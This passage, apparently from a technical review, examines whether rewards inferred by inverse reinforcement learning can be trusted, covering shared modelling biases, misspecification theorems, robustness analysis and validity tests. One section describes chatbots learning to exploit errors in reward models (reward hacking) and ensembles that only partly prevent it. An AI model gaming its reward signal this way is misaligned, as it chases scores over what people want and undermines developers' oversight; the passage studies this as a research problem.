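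Rolland and colleagues point out that one person observed in changing conditions can replace several experts. Recording a driver on a dry day and an icy day can therefore reveal more about the reward than recording the same driver on two dry days, as long as the driver's preferences stay the same. Villin and colleagues choose the conditions deliberately. Their method first cycles through all available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly selects the environment that should add the most information where the estimate is weakest, and observes the expert there. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

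### When the reward is not shared

These results identify the reward only under the assumption that the demonstrators share it. Suppose that M actually dislikes long gaps, with a reward of −3 for each. M then chooses a long gap 5% of the time, just as under the shaped reward in the table. An analyst who assumes a shared reward would find one that fits both drivers perfectly, and would wrongly conclude that L and M want the same thing and differ only in patience.

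The mistake is easier to notice in larger problems. With 100 states and three actions, two people supply 400 independent action probabilities, but a shared reward has only 299 numbers to fit them with, which leaves 101 checks on whether the reward is shared. Cao and colleagues' theorem allows for the possibility that no shared reward exists, and if one does, it is unique up to a constant. But probabilities estimated from real data are never exact, so they will always deviate slightly from what a shared reward predicts. The analyst therefore needs a statistical test of whether separate rewards fit much better, like the one choice modellers use to compare two surveys.

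### When skill looks like a difference in values

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues note that much earlier work on multiple experts assumed that they all had the same reward and differed only in reliability. Their own method and Choi and Kim's instead let rewards differ and assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Because noisier choices look like smaller reward weights, these methods may put a novice in a different group from an expert who has the same reward. An analyst can catch this error by checking whether the groups' rewards differ only in scale.

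That check fails if the novice also plans differently. Suppose that dropping back from a short gap to a long one subtracts 2 from the reward, and every step that ends with a long gap adds 1. An experienced driver with a discount factor of 0.9 drops back 60% of the time when the gap is short. A novice with the same reward who looks only one step ahead does so 27% of the time. This difference helps to identify their shared reward if the analyst knows how far ahead each driver looks, but if the analyst assumes that both look equally far ahead, the novice seems to care less about distance.

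Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's second model does not require a formula for how people err. The analyst states how close to optimal the demonstrators probably are, and the method gives more weight to rewards under which their behaviour is only slightly worse than optimal. This suits demonstrators who make unusual mistakes, but a consistent mistake still looks like good behaviour under some other reward. In Villin and colleagues' method, wrong assumptions about the expert, such as the wrong level of choice noise, add an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

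People with equal skill may also use different techniques. In *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) watched workers remove blemished onions from a processing line. The workers sometimes picked up an onion to inspect it and sometimes rolled the onions to check many at once, which was faster but less accurate. The researchers gave each technique its own reward and had a simulated robot demonstrate both. Their method, which penalises spreading the demonstrations over many groups, recovered both rewards accurately. But a worker who switches technique when the belt speeds up may have the same goal throughout, so the number of groups may not match the number of goals.

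An analyst could separate skill from values by first giving every demonstrator a task with a known reward, such as stopping a car as close as possible to a line for money. The analyst could estimate each person's skill from their errors on that task, then use the estimate when inferring the unknown reward. This would work only if the money matters about equally to everyone and skill at stopping carries over to the rest of their driving.

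## Can shared assumptions make inferred rewards agree?

An analyst who fits the same model to every driver makes the same mistakes for every driver. If the model assumes that people look further ahead than they do, for example, all the inferred weights will be wrong in a similar way, and the drivers will look more alike than they are. We can write a driver's estimated weight on one feature as a sum:

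estimate = driver's own value + common bias + noise

The common bias varies across features but is the same for every driver. Suppose the three parts are uncorrelated, and that across features the bias has a variance of 2 and the other two parts each have a variance of 1. If two drivers' own values are uncorrelated, their estimates share only the bias and so correlate at 2/4 = 0.50. The table compares this with an unbiased method and with a biased method that has unlimited data.

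| Correlation between | Bias and noise | Noise only | Bias only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drivers with unrelated values | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 |
| One driver's estimates from two sessions | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A driver's estimates and own values | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Bias makes the estimates agree more and reduces their accuracy. Collecting more data removes the noise but leaves the bias, so the estimates for drivers with unrelated values agree even more.

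These figures are profile correlations. A bias shared by all drivers does not raise an ICC across drivers, but an error that differs between drivers and stays consistent for each one does, as when some drivers always plan less far ahead than others.

### Where a common bias comes from

Each of the following assumptions can push the estimates for all drivers in the same direction.

| Assumption | Possible error | What all drivers then seem to want |
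|---|---|---|
| Degree of rationality | Drivers choose less noisily than the model assumes | Everything, too strongly |
| Planning horizon or discount | Drivers look less far ahead | Too little of what pays off late |
| List of features | Drivers brake early for their passengers' comfort, but the reward includes only speed and gap | A longer gap |
| Available options | Oncoming traffic, which the analyst did not record, prevents overtaking | To stay behind slow cars |
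| Regularisation (a penalty on large weights) | Records contain few near-collisions, so the penalty outweighs the evidence | Too little safety |

The first error is the least harmful, because it only rescales the weights. A wrong set of options can be much worse. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, showed that it can be catastrophic. Regularisation resembles the pooling in hierarchical models, except that it usually pulls weights towards zero instead of the group average.

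Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so analysts also need assumptions to choose one. Rawat and Rust note that economists often treat the discount factor as known. Another common assumption fixes the reward of one action in every state, for example by setting the reward for holding speed to 0. Rawat and Rust call this "far from innocuous", because the model fits the behaviour perfectly even if the assumption is wrong. In the earlier example with 100 states and three actions, the analyst would set 100 of the 300 numbers in each driver's reward, and those 100 would match across drivers whatever the drivers wanted.

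### Short-sighted players in a far-sighted model

Suppose a driving game gives 4 points for each of four manoeuvres, but some of the points arrive late. Players also like or dislike the manoeuvres themselves. The analyst knows the points and wants to infer these tastes. Players P and Q have unrelated tastes, but both use a discount factor of 0.7 per step, while the analyst assumes 0.95. Suppose also that the estimates have no noise.

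| Manoeuvre | Points arrive after | P's liking, true → inferred | Q's liking, true → inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 0 steps | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Change lane | 1 step | −1 → −2.0 | 1 → 0 |
| Drop back | 3 steps | 1 → −1.1 | −1 → −3.1 |
| Take an early exit | 6 steps | −1 → −3.5 | −1 → −3.5 |

For the early exit, P's choices reflect a liking of −1 plus points worth 4 × 0.7⁶ = 0.47, for a total of −0.53. The analyst thinks the points were worth 4 × 0.95⁶ = 2.94 to P and subtracts them, which gives an inferred liking of −3.47. Both players seem to dislike whatever brings points late, although P enjoys dropping back. Their inferred likings correlate at 0.69, while the correlation between their true likings is 0. A second session would give the same numbers.

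Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found errors of this kind in simulations. In a small grid with holes and two rewards, a demonstrator who plans at most four steps ahead heads for the nearer reward because the other is out of range. The standard model allows for noise but not for short-sightedness, so under that model the route is evidence that the nearer reward is worth almost as much as the other. In some simulations, inference with the standard model did worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess.

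Inferred rewards can also agree when the true rewards differ, as in a simulated driving task from the same paper. The driver had one of four possible rewards and had to merge into traffic, and this time the method was given the number of steps the driver planned ahead. Chan and colleagues measured its accuracy by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Giving all four rewards equal probability yields a log loss of 1.386. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the log loss was 1.383, because all four rewards led to much the same merging manoeuvre. Drivers with different rewards would therefore get nearly identical estimates, all close to the analyst's initial guess. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, a driver with a strong preference for speed overtook off the road, and the log loss fell to 0.690, about what one would get by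 narrowing the four rewards to two.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

No model of human planning will be completely right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why we cannot learn both how people plan and what their rewards are from the same records without further assumptions.

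They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into behaviour. If the planner is unknown, every reward fits every behaviour. Take a driver who always keeps a long gap. Apart from the obvious explanation, there are at least three others:

- The driver wants nothing and keeps a long gap out of habit.
- The driver enjoys each of these actions for its own sake and never looks ahead.
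- The driver hates each of these actions and always picks the most hated one.

Preferring simple explanations does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and planner. The three explanations above take little more code than the behaviour itself, but a realistic account of a fallible person who wants to arrive safely takes more. Reversing both the reward and the planner in that account adds almost no code, so an account of a driver who wants to crash but plans badly is about as simple as one of a driver who wants to arrive safely. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe their results as semi-formal, but the argument works for any language in which reversing a sign is easy.

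In a repeatability study, inferred rewards can agree between sessions even if they all have the wrong sign. An analyst who assumed that all drivers act as badly as they can by their own standards would infer every reward with its sign reversed. These rewards would fit the records just as well and correlate just as highly between sessions, since reversing both signs does not change the correlation. Observing the drivers on more roads would not necessarily expose the mistake.

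Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that analysts need "normative" assumptions about what counts as a sensible reward or planner, and that they cannot get these from behaviour alone. They add that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share such assumptions. If so, when two observers agree about what a driver wants, their judgments are not fully independent.

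### Which wrong models do no harm

In practice, analysts assume that people try to do well by their own standards and sometimes fail. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how wrong three such models can be before they damage the inferred reward. The Boltzmann model applies the exponential choice rule to the values actions would have if all later choices were perfect. In the maximum causal entropy model, those values account for noise in later choices and include the bonus for spreading choices out. The optimality model has no noise.

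| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the order of all policies | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Wrong noise level | Any, if the best action in each state is still the most likely one |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong noise level | Some others, which are hard to describe |
| Optimality | None | None |

Suppose drivers choose more noisily when the gap is short. The best action is still the most likely one in every state, so a method based on the Boltzmann model can still find the best way to drive. But it may rank the other ways of driving wrongly, because the noise level depends on the state.

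None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transitions. This result requires the inferred reward to have exactly the right optimal policies, so it left open whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, addressed this question using a STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards order policies the same way and 1 when they order them the opposite way. They prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transitions can put the inferred reward about 0.5 or more from the true one. By their formula, 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the rewards, which is a large error but smaller than the 90 degrees, or 0.71, between unrelated rewards. They nonetheless describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated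 rewards.

Their explanation uses three places, which we can think of as work, a service area and home. A driver leaving work can go home directly or stop at the service area on the way. We can take any reward, add 900 for driving to the service area, and subtract 1,000 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, these changes are potential shaping and do not affect behaviour, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. With a factor of 0.89, they add a bonus of 10 for stopping, which may outweigh everything else the driver cares about. If the two discount factors are closer together, larger numbers have the same effect.

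Few people are likely to have rewards with huge parts that almost cancel. The theorem covers the worst case among all conceivable rewards, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these errors. The restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it, and even then it may not be enough. On the single-lane road where speed and gap depend on each other, a driver with a weight of 1 on speed and 0.03 on the gap does best with a short gap if the discount factor is 0.93, and with a long gap if it is 0.95. If the driver's factor is 0.93 but the analyst assumes 0.95, the analyst sees the driver keep a short gap and infers a gap weight below 0.025. This weight is only slightly wrong, but at the analyst's discount factor the true and inferred rewards rank all ways of driving in opposite orders, because the benefits of speed and distance nearly cancel for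 this driver. For driver A, with a gap weight of 0.3, the same error in the discount factor would not reverse the ranking.

### A more favourable result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove a worst case, in which a tiny difference between real and assumed behaviour causes a huge error in the reward. But it requires people to deviate from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data. They then add a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if raising a weight makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Under this condition, and if the data determine the reward uniquely,

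average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's real probability to its assumed probability. The constant c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to the weights. The bound shrinks as the model of people improves, a property the worst-case theorems do not guarantee.

The bound can be very loose, though. Hong and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the divergence when the assumed discount factor is wrong. That limit is 30 with three actions, rewards between −1 and 1, a true factor of 0.8 and an assumed one of 0.9. The divergence could not exceed about 21 in this case, so the limit is uninformative. Their simulations are more encouraging, since smaller errors in the model of the demonstrator were associated with smaller errors in the reward in three grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game.

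Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten people, with the position of the landing pad as the unknown reward. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A model that assumes skilled play would probably place the pad too close to the middle for most of them, and this kind of shared bias makes separate estimates agree. Hong and colleagues combined the ten people's data into one policy, so we cannot tell how closely ten separate estimates would have matched. The estimated position improved as they made the assumed model more like the real players.

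Skalse and Abate object that this analysis assumes a unique best-fitting reward and measures error by the distance between parameters, which can be small even for opposite rewards. These objections are fair but matter less when the unknown reward is a single number, as in these experiments. A reward with two or three well-chosen features is probably closer to the favourable case, while a neural network with thousands of values is closer to the worst case.

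Even a small bias can produce a lot of agreement if people differ little, so we have to compare a bias with the differences between people to know whether it matters for agreement. If we divide all three variances in the opening example by ten, the estimates become much more accurate in absolute terms, but the estimates for two drivers with unrelated values still correlate at 0.50.

### Reward models that make the same mistakes

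Chatbot developers face a similar problem. They train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the chatbot to score highly on it. The chatbot may learn to exploit errors in the scores (reward hacking). One remedy is to combine several reward models into an ensemble, in the hope that the models make different errors.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) compared two kinds of ensemble of reward models. In one, the models differed only in the random numbers used for fine-tuning, the final stage of training on human preferences. In the other, they also differed in the random numbers used for pretraining, the earlier stage of learning from a large amount of text. Both kinds did better than single models, and the ensembles with separate pretraining generalised better. But some reward hacking remained even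 in these, because all the models in an ensemble made similar errors.

Later designs have not always made the models more independent. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles in which several small output layers share one large network to save computation. It also cites a comparison in which ensembles with separate adjustments inside the network resisted reward hacking better than those with only separate output layers. This fits the idea that averaging helps less when the models have more in common.

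If the common errors have a variance of 2 and each model's own errors a variance of 1, the formula gives a total error variance of 3 for one model and 2.1 for the average of ten. The disagreement among the models reflects only their own errors, so a developer who used it to measure uncertainty would miss two thirds of a single model's error variance. Repeated IRL training runs usually differ only in their random numbers, so they can agree because they share errors, like the ensembles that share their pretraining. The correlation between the two closely related IRL methods in the road games could also partly reflect shared errors.

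### Checking for agreement produced by the method

The simplest check is to change the assumptions and see whether the inferred rewards still agree. Here is the correlation between the rewards inferred for players P and Q under four assumed discount factors.

| Assumed discount factor | Correlation between P and Q |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.09 |
| 0.70 (true) | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 |

An analyst could tell from these numbers that the agreement depends heavily on the assumed discount factor, but not which factor is right, since neither the highest nor the lowest correlation marks the true one. Varying the type of planning as well as its strength is useful too. When Chan and colleagues gave the method the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it often did much better than the standard model. Confusing two types of short-sightedness, planning a fixed number of steps ahead and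 using a low discount factor, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. However, an error in an assumption the analyst never varies will remain in every version.

A second check compares two sessions of the same person with sessions of different people. In the opening example, these correlate at 0.75 and 0.50. The difference, 0.25, is the share of the variance that belongs to the individual. Subtracting removes the common bias, but it also removes any values that people share, such as wanting to avoid a crash. It does not remove errors that one person makes in every session, so a driver who always plans less far ahead than the others would still seem to have distinctive values.

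An analyst can separate shared values from common bias by running the same procedure on demonstrators who have no common goal. For example, the analyst can give simulated drivers random, unrelated rewards, let them drive the same road for as long as the real drivers did, and infer their rewards the same way. Any correlation between these inferred rewards must come from the road or the method. If inferred rewards correlate at 0.60 for real drivers and 0.40 for simulated ones, and the total variance is similar in both groups, shared values account for the difference of roughly 0.20.

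This works only if the simulated drivers make the same kinds of mistakes as real ones. If they plan exactly as the method assumes, its assumptions about planning cause no error, and the baseline will be too low. The analyst should therefore simulate several kinds of planning, including short-sighted ones, and report the range of baselines. Alternatively, the analyst can shuffle each real driver's actions across situations, which preserves how often the driver speeds up or brakes but breaks the link with the traffic. Any agreement that remains comes from these overall frequencies and from the method. Shuffling also removes the pattern that short-sighted planning leaves in the record, so it can reveal the effect of a penalty on large weights but not the error that made P and Q look alike.

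## Does agreement show that an inferred reward is correct?

When the true reward is unknown, an analyst can infer rewards with several methods or from several datasets and group the ones that are close together. Gleave and colleagues propose this as a use for reward distances and say that larger clusters "are more likely to be correct", because several methods arrived at a similar result. Written out, the argument has three premises:

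1. Methods that find the correct reward agree with one another.
2. Each method has a reasonable chance of finding it.
3. Methods that miss the correct reward make independent errors, so their results rarely agree.

The third premise matters most because it rules out the possibility that both methods made the same mistake. A reward function has so many possible values that two wrong methods would almost never agree closely by chance. When two methods do agree closely, nearly always either both have found the correct reward or both have made the same mistake. The premise may not hold for methods that share assumptions about planning, features or noise, because they can easily make the same mistake.

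The size of a cluster also depends on what the analyst chose to run. Ten training runs of one method can produce a cluster of ten inferred rewards, while a better method run once produces only a single reward outside that cluster.

Gleave and colleagues suggest a second use that avoids this problem. An analyst could inspect one reward in a cluster closely and use the regret bound to get some guarantees about the others. This would work even if all the rewards were wrong, because it requires only that they are similar, but the bound is weak in practice.

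### How much one agreement is worth

Suppose the first method's reward has an even chance of being correct, and a second method then gives a similar one. By Bayes' rule,

P(correct | agreement) = P(correct) × P(agreement | correct) / [P(correct) × P(agreement | correct) + P(wrong) × P(agreement | wrong)]

If the second method agrees with a correct reward with probability 0.9 and with a wrong one with probability 0.1, agreement raises the chance that the reward is correct from 0.50 to 0.90. If it instead agrees with a wrong reward with probability 0.8, agreement raises the chance only to 0.53. The two rewards could look the same in both cases, so the analyst has to estimate the probability of agreeing on a wrong reward from other evidence, such as tests on simulated demonstrators with known rewards.

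Adding more methods of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose the first reward has a 50% chance of being correct, a 25% chance of being wrong because of an assumption that all similar methods share, and a 25% chance of being wrong for a reason specific to the first method. A similar method has a 90% chance of agreeing in each of the first two cases and a 10% chance in the third. A method without the shared assumption has a 90% chance of agreeing if the reward is correct and a 10% chance if it is wrong.

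| Evidence | Correct | Shared error | First method's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first method | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| One similar method agrees | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Three similar methods agree | 67% | 33% | under 0.1% |
| Three similar methods and one different method agree | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |

Even a hundred similar methods could not raise the probability above two thirds, but the different method alone would have raised it from 50% to 90%.

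### Agreement among false models

Philosophers of science call a result robust if scientists reach it in several ways. The biologist Richard Levins defended this kind of evidence in 1966. He argued that every model of an animal population simplifies and is therefore partly false, but a result that appears in several models with different simplifications probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

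Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, gives a simple argument for why agreement should be evidence of correctness. If three methods each fail with probability 0.2, and their failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Wimsatt also warns that robustness is illusory when the methods only seem independent, with an example from evolutionary biology.

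Models can agree because they share unrealistic assumptions. Nearly all of twelve mathematical models that allowed for natural selection between whole groups of animals predicted that it would rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then found that it had strong effects in laboratory populations of flour beetles, and he re-examined the models. Five unrealistic assumptions were common among them, and each weakened group selection. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce. Every model made at least three of the five assumptions, and five models made all of them. Shared opinion does not explain the agreement, because some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection. IRL methods also have assumptions in common, such as the exponential choice rule, so they could agree on an incorrect reward.

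Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins's argument in 1993. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) explains that they distinguished three situations. If we know that at least one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true. If we know that they are all false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement is no evidence for the result. This seems a serious problem for inferred rewards, because no IRL method describes human planning exactly.

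In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replies that useful models are partly true. Each consists of a core that all the models share and a part that varies. If the core gives the same result with every plausible version of the variable part, the result follows from the core. Levins adds that the result has strong support only if we also have reason to trust the core.

Weisberg illustrates this with models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, the average number of predators per prey animal is rb/m, where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and b is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so the prey gain relative to the predators. The same happens in a model that limits the number of prey and in one where predators can eat only so much. The first model also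 produces endless regular cycles, but these disappear once the number of prey is limited. The models show that the prey will gain from the pesticide if each species mainly controls the other's numbers in the way they describe. Observation is needed to find out whether a particular lake or forest works this way.

Agreement between IRL methods supports the same kind of conditional statement. The core contains the recorded driving, the list of features and the exponential choice rule, while the size of the neural network or the penalty on large weights may vary. If the reward stays the same under these variations, it follows from the core. Orzack and Sober are right that this does not make the reward correct, since the choice rule or the list of features may be wrong. But the analyst does know which assumptions still need checking.

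### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that independence is the wrong requirement. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He repeated the observation with other kinds of pollen and then with powdered minerals. These experiments had almost everything in common, so an error in one would probably have affected the others. They were still informative because each could rule out a particular explanation. The other pollens showed that the motion was not due to the unusual shape of the first kind, and the minerals showed that it was not due to a force in living matter. The physicist Jean Perrin later used such results to argue that the motion came from the liquid.

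In Schupbach's account, a new observation counts if the favoured hypothesis strongly predicts the same result again and a rival strongly predicts a different one. Getting the same result then practically eliminates the rival. This supports the favoured hypothesis more if the rival was plausible to begin with and fitted the earlier evidence well. The different method in the Bayesian table has such a large effect because by then the shared error is the only serious rival left.

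The question for an inferred reward is therefore which explanation a repetition could rule out.

| Rival explanation for the first result | Repetition that could rule it out |
|---|---|
| Unlucky random numbers in training | New training run |
| Chance events in a short record | New session |
| The penalty on large weights | Method with a different penalty |
| Something specific to one road | Different road |
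| Wrong assumption about how far ahead people plan | Task in which every benefit is immediate |

The manoeuvres of players P and Q earned points after different delays. A second session would repeat the resulting error, but a version of the game that awards all points immediately would remove it. P's inferred liking for dropping back would then change from −1.1 to the correct value of 1, which would show that the delay caused the first result.

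In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) accepts Schupbach's account for experiments like Brown's but argues that it fails for many comparisons between models. It seems to fail for the two IRL methods that Kim and colleagues compared, only one of which assumes a limit on how far ahead people plan. If this difference matters, at most one of the methods can be right for good reasons, so "both methods work" cannot explain why they agree. If the difference doesn't matter, the methods were bound to agree, and no rival explanation predicted that they would disagree.

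Harris compares the two situations to questioning possible witnesses to a murder. In one room, exactly one person saw the crime, but the detective doesn't know who. If everyone independently names the same suspect, the witness must have named that suspect too, so the agreement is strong evidence. In another room, either everyone saw the crime or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer, so the detective learns nothing more after hearing the first one.

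The first room is also Orzack and Sober's favourable case, in which at least one source is right. Agreement can therefore support a reward even when Schupbach's account does not apply, as long as agreement is more probable if the reward is correct than if it is wrong. An analyst who can't tell which room the methods resemble still learns something from their agreement, but less than if the methods were known to resemble the first room.

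### Two motives and two methods

Campbell and Fiske devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix to check whether agreement comes from the thing measured or from the method. It contains the correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. Here is part of the matrix for the animal drives study, which used an activity wheel and an obstruction box, where an animal has to cross a barrier. Reliabilities are in brackets.

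| | Hunger, box | Thirst, box | Hunger, wheel | Thirst, wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hunger, box** | (0.58) | | | |
| **Thirst, box** | 0.54 | (not given) | | |
| **Hunger, wheel** | 0.48 | 0.31 | (0.83) | |
| **Thirst, wheel** | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.87 | (0.92) |

Campbell and Fiske look for four things:

- Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially. Hunger does so at 0.48 and thirst at 0.33.
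- These correlations should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods, here 0.35 and 0.31. Hunger passes, but thirst does not.
- They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, here 0.54 and 0.87. Both drives fail.
- The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern under every method. Checking this requires at least three traits.

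Measurement error does not explain the failure. Spearman's correction raises the correlation between the two hunger measures from 0.48 to 0.69, but it also raises the correlation between hunger and thirst on the wheel from 0.87 to about 1, so the wheel apparently could not measure the two drives separately.

A single correlation from such a matrix can be misleading. In another of their examples, interviews with 57 people gave a correlation of 0.64 between attitudes to one's father and to one's boss, which on its own would suggest a general attitude to authority. But the interview measure of attitude to the boss correlated at −0.10 with a measure of the same attitude from a checklist of character traits, so the two methods do not seem to have measured the same thing.

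For drivers, the two traits could be the weights on gap and speed, and the two methods could be IRL on simulator recordings and a choice survey about trips. There would be good evidence of validity if each weight correlated at about 0.6 between the methods, while the gap and speed weights correlated with each other at only about 0.2, both within and between methods.

IRL could easily fail this test in the same way as the activity wheel. Differences in scale between drivers are enough to make their gap and speed weights correlate. If the second method is another form of IRL applied to the same recordings, these differences will also raise the correlations between methods. When methods are not fully independent, Campbell and Fiske recommend looking at how far the same-trait correlations exceed the others.

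The road-game studies did not build such a matrix. The two measures of reward sensitivity from Jaffré and colleagues were practically uncorrelated, so they fail even the first requirement.

### Validity as a causal claim

In 2004, the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his co-authors proposed a stricter definition of validity. A test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's results. On this view, correlations may be evidence of validity, but they cannot establish it.

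Suppose the cautious drivers in a study also have slow reactions, and keep long gaps only for that reason. Their inferred gap weights would repeat from week to week, agree across IRL methods, and correlate with a questionnaire and a choice survey about caution, even though the weights measured reaction time. The researchers could detect the error with a multitrait-multimethod matrix only if they had included reaction time as one of the traits.

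An experiment could test the causal claim more directly. Researchers could raise the fine for a crash in a simulator and check whether the inferred weight on crashes rises. They could then keep the fine fixed and make the brakes respond more slowly. Drivers would keep longer gaps, but the inferred reward should stay the same if the analyst includes the slower brakes in the model. If people want to avoid fines, the first test would also reveal a reward with the wrong sign, which agreement between sessions cannot do. Passing both tests would still leave some doubt, because existing differences between drivers may not affect behaviour in the same way as a fine.

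Borsboom's other condition, that the attribute being measured must exist, is also relevant to inferred rewards. A survey of preferences about wind turbines does not meet this condition if people form those preferences only while answering.

### What disagreement implies

Disagreement can be more informative than agreement. In the earlier example, where the second method agrees with a correct reward with probability 0.9 and with a wrong one with probability 0.8, agreement raises the chance that the first reward is correct only from 0.50 to 0.53. Disagreement lowers it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.33. Methods with shared errors usually agree, so when they disagree, something has probably gone wrong. But if the second method often disagrees with correct rewards, the disagreement may just be its own mistake.

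The clearest evidence against an inferred reward is disagreement between two methods that analyse the same record. The driver had only one reward at the time, so if the results differ by more than the noise floor after removing shaping and scale, at least one is wrong. Schupbach gives a similar case from biology. Early electron microscopes showed bag-like structures in bacteria, called mesosomes. Biologists concluded that mesosomes were artefacts when they found that they appeared only when samples were prepared in certain ways.

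Disagreement between two sessions has more possible causes, since the person may have changed. It still limits what we can learn from a single estimate about lasting differences between people, but it does not show that either estimate was wrong for its own session.

A valid measure must sometimes give different results because what it measures has changed. A mouse that has just drunk its fill should want water less than it did an hour earlier, so a method that infers the same reward for water both times has probably missed the change. Brownian motion also varied with the liquid's temperature and the particles' size, but not with the particles' material. Molecular motion in the liquid could explain all three findings.

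Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, also argue that differences between occasions, raters or situations can be real, although researchers using the multitrait-multimethod matrix often treat them as method error. Their example uses data from 18,047 school students on five traits, including enjoyment and achievement, in each of five subjects. A student who reports enjoying biology but not physics may be accurate about both. Likewise, a driver's gap weights may differ between the motorway and town, and both sets may be accurate.

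An analyst who treats every agreement as a success and every disagreement as a change in the person could never discover that the method is wrong. It is better to predict, before inferring any rewards, which should change and in which direction. In the mouse experiment, the reward for water should fall after drinking, while the reward for returning home should change much less. If both fall equally, the mouse may just be choosing less consistently.
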